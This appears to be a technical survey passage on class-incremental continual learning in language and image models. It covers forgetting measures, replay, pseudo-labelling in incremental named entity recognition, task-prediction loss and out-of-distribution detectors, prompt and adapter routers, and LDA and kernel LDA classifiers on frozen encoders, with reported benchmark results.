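Learning features that separate tasks adds about ten points in the ten-task sequence and 15 in the 20-task sequence when all the old data is available. With 20 old images per class, it adds about six and seven points, respectively, and with only five it doesn't help.

Memory size matters more. In the ten-task sequence, the network trained only within tasks gains 22 points when its memory grows from 20 images per class to all of them. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that missing cross-task features don't cause most of the lost accuracy, and suggest that learning one task doesn't help enough with the others. Their evidence is that accuracy also rises with memory size when the network is given the task identity.

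But the 22 points also include an improvement in the output layer, which trains on 20 images per class in one case and 500 in the other. With more images, it learns better boundaries between tasks, even if the encoder's features separate them no better. The experiment therefore isolates the encoder's part of inter-task class separation and probably understates the whole.

### Forgetting or a harder problem?

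The usual measure of forgetting compares a task's final accuracy with its best earlier accuracy. In CIL, it therefore also counts errors caused by the added classes, as backward transfer does. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' *cumulative* measure keeps the set of possible answers fixed. For each k, they test the network on inputs from the first k tasks and let it choose only among those tasks' classes. They repeat the test after every later task and record how far accuracy falls from its highest value.

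Suppose a network scores 95% on task A after training on only that task. After training on task B, it scores 70% on the same inputs because it assigns some of them to task B's classes. If it still scores 95% when its choices are limited to task A's classes, the usual measure gives 25 points of forgetting and the cumulative measure gives none.

In the ten-task sequence with 20 stored images per class, average forgetting was 28.8 points by the usual measure and 0.4 by the cumulative measure. With two stored images per class, the figures were 81.6 and 4.0. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main reason accuracy falls in class-incremental learning.

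The conclusion holds for networks that replay old data, but the measure can understate forgetting. With five images per class, final accuracy is only 19%, yet cumulative forgetting is 1.6 points. The networks were already confusing the first k tasks with one another when each test began, so they had little accuracy left to lose. The measure also subtracts improvement from damage, so a network that forgets some differences within old tasks but gets better at telling those tasks apart could show no forgetting.

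Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on a pre-trained language model. The closest evidence is from the probing studies: Tao and colleagues found little forgetting within tasks but a lot between them, and Zheng and colleagues' probes suggest that on CLINC150 the model mainly lacks boundaries in the output layer rather than features. The retrieval test on FewRel suggests that features can also be missing when the classes are closely related.

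### What replay adds

Replay trains the model on old and new texts in the same phase, so the model learns to score "card lost" above "weather" and "alarm" on a stored message about a lost card. The proof shows that regularisation cannot provide this comparison. If the encoder keeps learning, it can also learn features that distinguish the tasks. In Wu and colleagues' CIL tests on CLINC150, BERT scored 82% with replay and 12% with EWC.

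A few stored examples of an old class don't determine its boundary with a new class. Suppose the stored texts all have values near 2 on some feature, while the new class's texts have values above 4. Any boundary from 2.5 to 4 classifies the training data perfectly. But if other texts from the old class have values up to 3.5, a boundary at 2.5 will misclassify those above 2.5.

Lanzillotta and colleagues found this pattern in image networks, including pre-trained ones. A small memory of old examples was enough to keep old classes separable by a linear probe, but the network's own output layer needed a much larger one. The difference between the probe and the output layer disappeared only when the network replayed nearly all the old data, and it was much smaller when each task had its own output layer. They attribute the difference partly to neural collapse, in which training pulls the few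 stored examples of a class into a tight cluster. The class then looks more compact than it is, and many boundaries fit the stored examples but not the whole class.

How many old examples a language model needs to store depends on its features. On CLINC150, storing even one text per class raises RoBERTa's accuracy far above the last-task figure. Wang, Song and colleagues found that accuracy on FewRel and TACRED fell as the memory shrank from 20 examples per relation to five. *SuRe* (2025) reports that replay with T5 tends to improve as the memory grows. *CL²GEC* (2025) found no steady improvement with more memory in language models that correct Chinese grammar, and storing 2% or 5% of the old data often worked better than storing 10%. But grammar correction has no growing set of classes to separate, so this result is weak evidence about CIL.

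Storing 20 texts per class in CLINC150 would mean keeping 3,000 texts, a fifth of the training data. Training also takes longer. For every class to appear equally often during the last of the 15 tasks, the model has to process 14 old texts for each new one, which takes about as much computation as training on all the data again. With a small memory, many of those old texts are repeats. If privacy law or a customer agreement requires the bank to delete old messages, it can't keep any.

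### When new data mislabel the old classes

In named entity recognition, a model labels each word in a sentence as part of an entity, such as a person or a city, or as "O" for no entity. When the model learns a new entity type, the training data usually mark only that type. Suppose it has already learned people and cities, is now learning organisations, and will learn dates later. In "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich on Monday", only "Siemens" has an entity label, while "Maria Lopez", "Munich" and "Monday" are labelled "O".

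In incremental named entity recognition, old classes still appear in the new data, unlike in CLINC150, but they are wrongly given the non-entity label "O". Training therefore teaches the model that a person's name, for example, is not an entity. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning "O" Helps for Learning More* that this causes severe confusion between entities and "O", making old types harder to tell apart and new types harder to learn.

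The "O" label is still partly useful. "Maria Lopez" is not an organisation, and training on "O" lowers the "organisation" logit for that name, which provides part of the missing comparison between old and new classes. The harm comes from lowering the "person" logit and raising the "O" logit. Freezing the old weights prevents the drop in the "person" logit, which may be why non-entity words could help SEQ\* in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

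Because old entities still occur in the new sentences, the old model may be able to label them. Before training on the new type, it predicts a label for each word marked "O". If it labels "Maria Lopez" as a person, that label replaces "O" as the training target. Words that belong to the new type keep their correct labels. These *pseudo-labels* let the model compare old and new classes during training without any stored text.

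The old model's mistakes also become training targets. *Continual Named Entity Recognition without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2023) therefore uses only the old model's predictions that have high enough confidence. *Task Relation Distillation and Prototypical Pseudo Label for Incremental Named Entity Recognition* (2023) instead adjusts each prediction by how close the word's features are to the average features of each entity type. A word far from the average for "person" becomes less likely to get that label.

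Neither method can recover future types, because the old model has never learned them. "Monday" is labelled "O" until the task that introduces dates, and the model then has to unlearn that label. Ma and colleagues address this by looking for clusters of similar words within "O" that may be entities of an unknown type and training the encoder to keep them apart from ordinary words.

Even when the pseudo-labels are correct, the sentences are still biased in which entity types appear together. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Balanced Contextual Learning for Incremental Named Entity Recognition*, counted these pairings. In the data for an earlier task, people appeared about equally often with cities, countries and locations, but in the data for organisations they appeared mostly with organisations, so the model learned about people in an unusually narrow context. Zhang and colleagues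 train on each sentence twice, once as written and once without the words for the new entity, and penalise differences between the two in how the model treats the old entities. This improved on earlier methods across ten settings on three datasets.

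## How much error does guessing the task add?

In 2022, Kim and colleagues showed that a CIL model's loss is the sum of two losses, one from identifying the task and one from choosing the class within it. TIL has only the second, so researchers can separately measure the loss that comes from not knowing the task.

### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose class j belongs to task k and to no other task. The probability that an input x has class j is then:

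P(class j | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x)

The first factor is the model's *within-task prediction* and the second is its *task prediction*. A model with one softmax over all the classes makes both predictions, even if it was not designed to. Its probability for a task is the sum of the probabilities of that task's classes, and its within-task probabilities come from a softmax over that task's logits alone.

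For the lost-card message in the first worked example, the model gave "card lost" 24% and "balance" 12% in CIL, so it gave the banking task a total of 36%. Within that task, it gave "card lost" 67%. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.36 gives 0.24, the probability of "card lost" in CIL.

Cross-entropy loss is a negative logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the CIL loss on any input is its within-task loss plus its task-prediction loss. For the lost-card message, the sum is 0.403 + 1.022 = 1.425, so task prediction accounts for 72% of the loss.

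Neither loss can be negative, so each is at most as large as the total. A low CIL loss therefore requires both good within-task prediction and good task prediction, and having both guarantees it. Kim and colleagues state this as a pair of theorems. The result nearly restates the rules of probability, so it applies to any trained classifier but, as they acknowledge, doesn't provide a way to train a good one.

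### Task prediction as out-of-distribution detection

*Out-of-distribution detection* means recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a model was trained on. A detector for the banking task should accept messages about lost cards and reject messages about the weather. Kim and colleagues prove that good task prediction implies good out-of-distribution detection, and vice versa.

A task predictor can serve as a set of detectors, one for each task, by using each task's probability as its detector's probability of accepting the input. No detector then has a higher loss than the task predictor. For example, if the predictor gives the right task a probability of 90%, the wrong tasks share the remaining 10%, so each of their detectors rejects the input with a probability of at least 90%.

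Going the other way, a system can divide each detector's acceptance probability by the sum over all detectors to get task probabilities. Here the errors add up. If detector i has loss δ(i) and the right task is k, the task-prediction loss is at most:

e^δ(k) × the sum of (1 − e^−δ(i)) over all tasks i

Suppose the right detector accepts an input with 99% probability and each wrong detector accepts it with 1% probability. With two tasks, the right detector's share of the summed probabilities is 99%. With 15 tasks, its share falls to 0.99 / (0.99 + 14 × 0.01), or about 88%.

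The same thing happens when detectors make yes-or-no decisions. If each of the 14 wrong-task detectors in a 15-task system accepts an input 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 14 reject it 0.99^14 = 87% of the time. This falls to 75% with 30 tasks and 48% with 75 tasks. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because an ambiguous text can mislead several at once. Depending on how much their mistakes coincide, all 14 could reject between 86% and 99% of inputs. A false acceptance does no harm if the right detector gives a higher score.

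Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured this for images in *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They gave each task its own output layer and a small set of parameters that rescale the features of a shared, pre-trained network. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into different numbers of tasks.

| Tasks | Right task predicted | Right class, once the task is right | CIL accuracy |
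|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.8% | 95.6% | 69.6% |
| 20 | 70.8% | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| 25 | 70.4% | 98.5% | 69.4% |
| 50 | 68.5% | 99.5% | 68.2% |

Task prediction gets only four points worse as the number of tasks rises fivefold. The total number of classes is fixed, so each detector has fewer classes to cover, and splitting the classes into more tasks mostly turns mistakes within a task into mistakes between tasks. In the bank's case, each new task adds classes, so within-task prediction would not get easier and offset the worse task prediction.

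### When tasks overlap

Kim and colleagues assume that no input belongs to two tasks. This may not hold in Topic3, where a text about a new web browser could belong to either "Sci/Tech", from the AG News dataset, or "Computers & Internet", from Yahoo, which are in different tasks.

The two factors still multiply to give the model's probability for each label, because the labels remain distinct. But the task-prediction loss can no longer reach zero. If a text is equally likely to come from either dataset, a model does best by giving each task a probability of 50%. Its loss is then log 2, or 0.69, and it gets half of such texts wrong, even though a human reader might accept either answer.

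Kim and colleagues suggest that if a later dataset repeats a class, its examples of that class can be treated as more data for the original one. If "dog" appears in two datasets, for instance, it stays in the first task, and the second task contains only the new classes. This doesn't work for classes that only partly overlap. Many "Sci/Tech" articles aren't about computers, so merging "Sci/Tech" with a class about computers would lose the distinction between them.

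Overlapping topics need not mean that the texts themselves are hard to tell apart. AG News contains news reports and Yahoo contains questions and answers, so the style can reveal the task. MoCL, the modular system that Wang, Adel and colleagues tested in 2024, learned both datasets along with three others. These are its accuracies with BERT, averaged over four training orders:

| Dataset | TIL | CIL | Loss in points |
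|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2% | 98.5% | 0.7 |
| AG News | 94.1% | 93.0% | 1.1 |
| Yelp | 64.1% | 61.9% | 2.2 |
| Yahoo | 77.7% | 70.1% | 7.6 |
| Amazon | 62.0% | 46.4% | 15.6 |

AG News loses very little. The largest loss is on Amazon, where the model rates product reviews on the same five-point scale as Yelp's business reviews. This fits the idea that overlap makes task prediction harder, but the results aren't broken down by class, so they don't show how many of the Yahoo errors involve computers. Writing style would be less useful for identifying the task in a banking app, because the same customers write all the messages.

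### Measuring the cost from two accuracies

Most studies report accuracies, not losses. For a single trained model, the task-incremental and class-incremental accuracies are enough to estimate how often the model gets an answer wrong only because it isn't told the task.

A correct CIL answer requires both the right class within the task and the right task, so:

CIL accuracy / TIL accuracy = the share of inputs classified correctly within their task whose task the model also infers correctly

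In Wu and colleagues' results for BERT, the ratios are 0.89 for replay on CLINC150 and 0.73 for joint training on WebRED. Of the texts that BERT classifies correctly when given the task, it therefore assigns 11% to the wrong task in the first case and 27% in the second. After sequential fine-tuning on CLINC150, the ratio is only 0.29, so BERT assigns 71% of these texts to the wrong task.

The ratio covers only inputs that the model classifies correctly within their task, so it doesn't measure overall task-prediction accuracy. The model may have inferred the task correctly for anywhere from none to all of the remaining inputs, so overall task-prediction accuracy lies between the CIL accuracy and the CIL accuracy plus the TIL error rate. For BERT on CLINC150, this range is 82% to 90% with replay and 15% to 64% after sequential fine-tuning.

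All of this holds only if both scores come from the same trained model and the same within-task scores. If the TIL model was trained separately, the ratio also includes any difference between the two training runs.

### Adding a detector to task-specific masks

Kim and colleagues' theorems suggest that one way to do CIL is to take a method that already prevents forgetting in TIL and give each task's model a good detector. They tried this with HAT and with SupSup, which keeps a network's random initial weights fixed and learns a mask for each task that selects which weights to use.

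Each test image went through the network once per task, with a different mask each time, so the task identity wasn't needed to choose a mask. The prediction was the class with the highest output across all tasks. The highest output within each task acts as that task's detector score.

They also replaced the ordinary training of each task with CSI, a method for training detectors. CSI makes rotated copies of the training images and teaches the network to treat them as different from the originals, which gives it something to reject even though it has no images from other tasks. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with networks trained from scratch:

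| Method | TIL, 10 tasks | CIL, 10 tasks | Ratio | TIL, 20 tasks | CIL, 20 tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0% | 41.1% | 0.49 | 85.0% | 25.6% | 0.30 |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 63.3% | 0.69 | 94.3% | 54.6% | 0.58 |
| SupSup | 87.9% | 44.6% | 0.51 | 91.6% | 34.7% | 0.38 |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0% | 65.1% | 0.70 | 95.3% | 60.2% | 0.63 |
| DER++ (replay) | 84.0% | 53.7% | 0.64 | 86.6% | 46.6% | 0.54 |

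HAT almost eliminates forgetting. When the number of tasks doubles, its TIL accuracy barely changes, but its CIL accuracy falls by more than a third. With ten tasks, DER++ has the same TIL accuracy as HAT but scores 13 points higher in CIL, probably because its 2,000 stored images let it compare old classes with new ones during training. With CSI, the mask methods outperform DER++ without storing any images.

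CSI also improves TIL accuracy, so better task prediction explains only part of the gain. For HAT with ten tasks, the TIL improvement alone would have raised CIL accuracy from 41% to 45%, with the ratio still at 0.49. The other 18 points come from the higher ratio.

Explicitly guessing the task had worked poorly in earlier systems. iTAML infers the task from a batch of test images that all come from the same task. When it received one image at a time, its accuracy on the ten-task sequence was 33.5%. On five tasks from CIFAR-10, SupSup's procedure for guessing the task scored 50.2%, while taking the highest output across all tasks scored about 62%.

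It is unclear how well the recipe transfers to language models, because rotating an image has no direct equivalent for text. Lin, Shao and colleagues also report in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that CSI's training does not work well with a pre-trained image model.

### One network, many detectors

Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They used HAT to train small adapter modules inside a frozen, pre-trained image model, then applied 12 different detectors to the same trained network. Each detector scored the image for every task, and the system chose a class from the highest-scoring task. TIL accuracy was therefore the same with every detector, at 95.7% on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and 97.5% with 20.

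They measured each detector's quality by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random image from its own task than to a random image from another task. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. The table shows six of the 12.

| Detector score | AUC, 10 tasks | CIL, 10 tasks | AUC, 20 tasks | CIL, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm (size of gradients) | 84.0% | 48.6% | 80.8% | 22.9% |
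| ODIN (adjusted softmax) | 89.8% | 61.7% | 92.5% | 53.2% |
| Highest softmax probability | 89.0% | 62.9% | 91.7% | 59.5% |
| Highest logit | 91.0% | 69.2% | 92.7% | 64.1% |
| Distance to the nearest class average | 86.9% | 69.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| VIM (features and logits) | 91.0% | 72.8% | 93.5% | 69.8% |

With 20 tasks, changing only the detector changes class-incremental accuracy by up to 47 points. Even with the best of the 12 detectors, more than a quarter of the inputs that the model would classify correctly if it knew the task are assigned to the wrong task.

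Better detectors generally give better CIL accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested 20 detection methods, including eight that change how the network trains. The correlation between AUC and CIL accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 on five image sequences. But the relationship isn't exact. With ten tasks, the distance score has an AUC four points lower than the highest logit but almost the same CIL accuracy. With 20 tasks, ODIN has a higher AUC than the highest softmax probability, but its CIL accuracy is six points lower.

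### Why good detectors can disagree

AUC is calculated from one detector's scores on different inputs, but CIL chooses a task by comparing all the detectors' scores on the same input. Suppose the banking detector scores banking messages from 6 to 8 and all other messages from 3 to 5. The weather detector scores weather messages from 1 to 2 and all others below zero. Each detector separates its own messages from the rest perfectly, so both have an AUC of 100%. But a weather message gets at least 3 from the banking detector and at most 2 from the weather detector, so the system sends every weather message to the banking task.

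This happens because nothing in training sets the level of one task's scores relative to another's, just as with logits when the loss leaves out the old classes.

Kim and colleagues saw signs of it when they applied ODIN to existing CIL methods. For LwF, which penalises changes in the old classes' outputs, ODIN lowered the AUC from 88.3% to 87.1% but raised CIL accuracy from 45.3% to 51.8%. They attribute the gain to ODIN's rescaling, which happened to reduce LwF's strong bias towards recent tasks. BiC had already corrected this bias, and ODIN lowered its accuracy from 52.9% to 48.7%.

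Zhou and colleagues' system is a more extreme case. Each output layer has an extra "unknown" class, trained on stored images from earlier tasks, and the system picks the task whose output layer gives "unknown" the lowest probability. The first task has no earlier tasks, so its output layer has no such examples to train on and always gives "unknown" a probability near zero. Without a correction, the system assigned every image to the first task, which was right 10% of the time with ten tasks. Zhou and colleagues then added a final stage that trains every output layer on the same stored images, with images from all the other tasks labelled "unknown". This raised task-prediction accuracy to 72.8%.

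Kim and colleagues correct the scores more simply, by rescaling and shifting each task's outputs, much as BiC does for new classes. They fit the scaling and shifting constants on a small set of stored images. On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, this raised the CIL accuracy of HAT with CSI from 54.6% to 58.0%, but added only 0.3 points for SupSup with CSI. TIL accuracy stays the same because the correction doesn't change the order of scores within a task. In both systems, making the detectors comparable required data from several tasks at once.

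### How TPL predicts the task

Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary detectors solve a harder problem than necessary. An ordinary detector has to reject any input outside its own classes, including kinds nobody anticipated. In CIL, a test input that doesn't belong to one task must belong to another task the model has already learned, so the detector can compare how closely the input resembles this task and the others.

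Comparing an input with the other tasks, as well as with task A, can change which task it appears to belong to. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in every task, but a standard deviation of 1 in task A and 0.1 in the others. An input with a value of 0 is the most typical of task A, but it is ten times as likely in the other tasks. An input with a value of 1 is less typical of task A, but it almost certainly belongs there because it is almost impossible in the other tasks. A detector that used only task A's data would wrongly rank the first input as more likely to belong to A.

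The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that the best test of this kind uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability density of the input under task A divided by its density under the other tasks. Lin and colleagues' method, TPL (task-id prediction based on likelihood ratio), approximates this ratio using stored examples.

During training, TPL uses HAT's masks to protect earlier tasks. Each task's model learns its own classes and one extra class, "others", from stored examples of earlier tasks. At test time it drops the extra class and does the following for each task:

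1. It computes the input's features with that task's mask and applies a softmax over the task's classes, which gives the within-task probabilities.
2. It measures how close the features are to the nearest class average in the task. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the features normally vary a lot.
3. It measures how far the features are from the nearest stored examples of all the other tasks.
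4. It adds the two results. The total is high when the input is close to this task and far from the others, and it stands in for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.
5. It combines this total with the task's highest logit in such a way that a high value of either gives the task a high score. To make the tasks comparable, it first divides the logit and the closeness measure by their averages on the task's training data.

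A softmax over these scores gives the task probabilities. As in Kim and colleagues' formula, TPL multiplies each task's probability by the probability of each class within that task, then picks the class with the highest product.

With the pre-trained model, HAT alone averaged 63.4% in CIL over five image sequences. Adding the highest logit as a detector raised this to 68.7%, and adding the likelihood ratio instead raised it to 71.3%. The full method reached 76.2%, five points below joint training. To keep the model from seeing the test classes during pre-training, Lin and colleagues removed 389 similar classes from its training data.

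The lemma guarantees the best test only when both densities are known. TPL estimates the density of the other tasks from at most 2,000 stored images, although halving the memory lowered its score by less than a point. TPL also needs stored data, so a bank that has to delete old messages could not carry out step 3 and would have to use a detector that uses one task's data at a time.

### Choosing among prompts and adapters

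Language-model systems often give each task its own *adapter* (a small module inside the frozen network) or its own *prefix* or *prompt* (a set of learned vectors that the model processes along with the text). When the task identity isn't given, a *router* has to choose which task's adapter, prefix or prompt to use.

*Rehearsal-free Continual Language Learning via Efficient Parameter Isolation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simplest routers. The system, EPI, trains a prefix for each task, adding less than 0.3% to BERT's parameters. To choose a prefix, it runs the text through BERT without any prefix. It then finds the class whose average features are closest to the text's by Mahalanobis distance, and loads the prefix for that class's task.

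Another method, running the text with every prefix and choosing the most confident answer, did poorly. A softmax always divides 100% of the probability among its own classes, so the model can still give a very confident answer with a prefix for an unrelated task.

EPI largely avoids incomparable scores because it computes every distance with the same frozen encoder. Wang, Liu and colleagues at first measured the variation in features separately for each task, which put the distances on very different scales. They solved this by using one shared measure of variation for all tasks.

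The table compares EPI with MoCL. EPI's TIL scores in the last three rows come from training a separate module for each task, which Wang, Adel and colleagues describe as identical to EPI when it is given the task identity. The AfriSenti scores are F1 percentages, and the others are accuracies.

| Benchmark | EPI, TIL | EPI, CIL | MoCL, TIL | MoCL, CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets, BERT | 79.0 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 74.1 |
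| Four of the five, T5 with few examples | 75.1 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 56.8 |
| Web of Science, BERT | 82.8 | 77.8 | 90.6 | 79.2 |
| AfriSenti, AfroXLMR | 52.4 | 43.1 | 56.8 | 45.6 |

On the five datasets, EPI loses only 1.7 points without the task identity, and its ratio is 0.98. The datasets differ in subject and style, which makes routing easy. Both systems lose about 19 points with T5, which had only 16 training examples per task. That is very little data for learning what a task's texts look like, although the different language model may also contribute to the loss.

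CIL accuracy can't be calculated by simply multiplying the average accuracies of task prediction and classification within a task, because the two kinds of error can overlap. On Web of Science, EPI picks the right task for 85.8% of documents and classifies 82.8% correctly when given the task. If the errors were independent, its CIL accuracy would be 71%, but it is 77.8%, because the documents EPI assigns to the wrong task are often ones it would have misclassified anyway. Kim and colleagues' formula accounts for this overlap by multiplying the two probabilities for each input separately.

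The choice of pre-trained model also affects task-prediction accuracy. On Web of Science, replacing BERT with SciBERT, a model of the same size trained on scientific papers, raised task-prediction accuracy from 85.8% to 88.0% and CIL accuracy from 77.8% to 79.9%. BERT-large, which is three times the size, did no better than SciBERT.

A learned router can do much worse. L2P learns a key vector for each prompt in a pool and retrieves the prompts whose keys best match the input. Wang, Liu and colleagues adapted it to BERT and trained it on smaller samples of the five datasets without storing old texts. It scored 29.9%, about the same as sequential fine-tuning, while EPI scored 74.4%. L2P shares its prompts among tasks, so forgetting in the prompts may also contribute to the difference.

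MoCL blends its modules in CIL, so it never picks a single task. Each module's weight is the cosine similarity between the input's features and a vector learned for that module's task. Training moves this vector closer to the features of the task's texts.

MoCL uses a single module in TIL, so its computation differs between the two settings and the ratio of the scores no longer has its usual meaning. In two of the three training orders on AfriSenti, MoCL did better on Amharic without the task identity than with it, scoring 63.6% instead of 58.5% in one of them. Modules for other languages evidently helped. A model that used the same scores in both settings could not do better without the task identity.

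Blending can also greatly reduce accuracy. With T5, the gap between TIL and CIL was 24 and 28 points in two training orders but only five in the third. In the two orders with large gaps, DBPedia came first, and MoCL's accuracy on it fell from 98% with the task identity to 41% and 32% without it. One possible cause is that the first module is trained alone and later blended with modules that did not exist at the time. But Yahoo came first in the third order and lost less than four points, so coming first is not enough to cause the large drop.

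Later systems keep the same basic design. *Learn it or Leave it* (2024) introduces MoCL-P, a version of MoCL that prunes modules to limit how much the system grows with each task. Zeng (2025) starts each new module from the parameters of earlier ones and reports higher accuracy than EPI when the task identity isn't given. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better modules and how much from better routing. Separating the two would require TIL and CIL scores for the same system.

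Models that link images with text also use routers. In 2026, Cui, Zhou and colleagues introduced *iGSP*, which estimates an image's task and then activates a router trained for that task. The router chooses among adapters that tasks can share. If the estimate is wrong, *iGSP* activates the wrong router, even if the adapters are good.

*Information-Theoretic Decoupled Prompt Tuning for Continual Learning* avoids prompt retrieval. It notes that methods such as L2P are sensitive to the size of the prompt pool and the number of prompts they retrieve. Its image classifier attaches a learned prompt to each class name and compares the image with all the classes at once. This removes the router, but the classifier still predicts the task implicitly, because the probabilities of a task's classes sum to a probability for that task.

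## Can a frozen language model with class statistics close the gap?

EPI uses the distance between a text's features and each class average only to choose a prefix. A system can also use this distance to choose the class directly, without prefixes or further training. It passes each training text through the frozen language model once and stores a few statistics about the features.

The simplest version, *nearest class mean*, stores the average μ(c) of the features of each class's training texts. It assigns a new text to the class whose mean is closest, by straight-line distance or cosine similarity. For the 150 classes of CLINC150 and a model with 768 features, it stores 115,200 numbers, as many as the weights of an ordinary output layer.

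Straight-line distance weights every feature equally. But some features vary widely among texts of the same class, so a large difference in one of them is weak evidence that two texts belong to different classes.

### How LDA uses the spread of the features

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, score class c for a text with features x as:

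score(c) = x · Σ⁻¹μ(c) − ½ μ(c) · Σ⁻¹μ(c)

This has the same form as an ordinary output layer, with Σ⁻¹μ(c) as the weight vector and the second term as the bias. The class with the highest score is also the nearest by Mahalanobis distance. The formula treats all classes as equally common, but *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) gives a version that adds the logarithm of each class's expected share of the inputs.

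Suppose class 1 has its mean at (0, 0) and class 2 at (3, 1). Within each class, the two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A text has the features (2, 0.1).

| Measure | Class 1 | Class 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared straight-line distance | 4 + 0.01 = 4.01 | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 | Class 2 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4/4 + 0.01/0.25 = 1.04 | 1/4 + 0.81/0.25 = 3.49 | Class 1 |
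| LDA score | 0 | −1.225 | Class 1 |

The text is 2 away from class 1 on the first feature, which is only one standard deviation, and 0.9 away from class 2 on the second feature, which is 1.8 standard deviations. If the two classes are equally common and Gaussian, nearest class mean misclassifies about 20% of their texts and LDA about 11%.

LDA may have another advantage with language models, whose features often lie in a narrow cone. Adding the same vector to every text's features pushes cosine similarities towards 1 but doesn't change the Mahalanobis distances that LDA uses. Momeni and colleagues used cosine similarity for their nearest-mean classifier.

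### Why new classes do not overwrite old ones

When a class with n training texts arrives, the system computes its mean μ and updates the covariance. If it has already learned from N texts, the update is:

new Σ = [N × old Σ + the sum of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over the n new texts] / (N + n)

The means of the old classes don't change. The old covariance and the count N contain everything the formula needs from the old texts, so the system can delete those texts. After the last class, the statistics are the same as if all the data had been available at once, regardless of the order in which the classes arrived. When Momeni and colleagues shuffled the classes into different tasks, the accuracy of nearest class mean and LDA had a standard deviation of 0.00.

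The system recomputes the weight vector of each old class, Σ⁻¹μ(c), whenever the shared covariance Σ changes. Each update only improves the estimate of Σ, whereas gradient descent on new texts pushes old weight vectors away from the features of those texts.

The scores are comparable because the same frozen encoder produces all the features and the same Σ sets the scale of every distance. Separately trained output layers don't share a common scale.

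*Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the update further for an image classifier that learns while in use. The method freezes Σ after an initial set of classes and updates only the mean of a new class, one labelled example at a time. The means are independent, so classes can't interfere with each other. The paper reports accuracy very close to joint training.

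They also point out that LDA scores are unsuitable for detecting inputs from unknown classes. The score leaves out the part of the Mahalanobis distance that is the same for every class, so a text far from all the class means can still get a high score for one of the classes. This does no harm in CIL, where every input belongs to a learned class, but a banking assistant would need a separate check for requests that fit none of its learned classes.

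### What the kernel version adds

LDA can draw only flat boundaries. Suppose a feature x is near −1 or 1 for texts of one class and near 0 for texts of another. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LDA can't separate them. Replacing x with cos(πx) moves the first class near −1 and the second near 1, so a flat boundary can separate them.

*Kernel linear discriminant analysis* (KLDA), the method Momeni and colleagues propose, computes 5,000 cosines of this kind with random settings and then applies LDA to the results. These *random Fourier features* are:

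z(j) = √(2/D) × cos(ω(j) · x + β(j)), for j from 1 to D = 5,000

Each ω(j) is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/σ, and each β(j) is a random number between 0 and 2π. The system draws them once, before the first task, so old and new texts go through the same transformation.

With these settings, the dot product of two transformed texts approximates the *radial basis function kernel*, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), a similarity measure that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Computing the kernel exactly for 10,000 training texts would require a table of 100 million similarities, including those between new texts and old ones that are no longer available.

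Momeni and colleagues chose σ by experiment for each language model and used the same value across datasets. A developer training a model on classes in sequence would have to choose σ before seeing the later classes.

KLDA can also be run as an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from five versions with different random settings. For 150 classes, one version stores about 29.5 million numbers, including 25 million for the covariance matrix. Five versions store about 148 million, slightly more than the 139.5 million parameters of BART-base, the language model in the main experiments. Each new class adds only 5,000 numbers to each version, so the total grows slowly.

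Training a single KLDA model on CLINC150 took about ten seconds, compared with four minutes for joint training and 11 to 23 minutes for the methods that fine-tune the language model in sequence.

### Results on text

Momeni and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets with BART-base and no stored texts. HWU contains requests to a digital assistant, and their version of DBpedia has 70 categories of Wikipedia article. These are the CIL accuracies after the last task, in per cent:

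| Method | CLINC150, 10 tasks | Banking77, 7 tasks | DBpedia, 7 tasks | HWU, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 42.06 | 31.80 | 43.45 | 30.95 |
| EWC | 45.73 | 38.40 | 44.99 | 34.01 |
| L2P | 30.66 | 31.45 | 23.52 | 24.04 |
| Nearest class mean | 83.60 | 71.10 | 75.70 | 73.30 |
| LDA | 93.71 | 89.09 | 93.42 | 86.41 |
| KLDA | 95.90 | 92.23 | 94.13 | 87.27 |
| KLDA ensemble | 96.62 | 93.03 | 94.53 | 89.78 |
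| Joint training | 95.33 | 91.36 | 94.83 | 88.60 |

Even nearest class mean beats every method that keeps training the model, including VAG, which generates class names as text and reached 76.42% on CLINC150. LDA, which adds a shared covariance to the class means, gains another 10 to 18 points. LDA alone comes within 2.3 points of joint training on all four datasets, so the kernel and the ensemble account for only a small part of the improvement.

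The ensemble scores higher than joint training on three datasets, but the test sets are small, so the results suggest a rough tie more than a win. This version of CLINC150 has 750 test texts, so the ensemble's lead of 1.29 points there is about ten texts.

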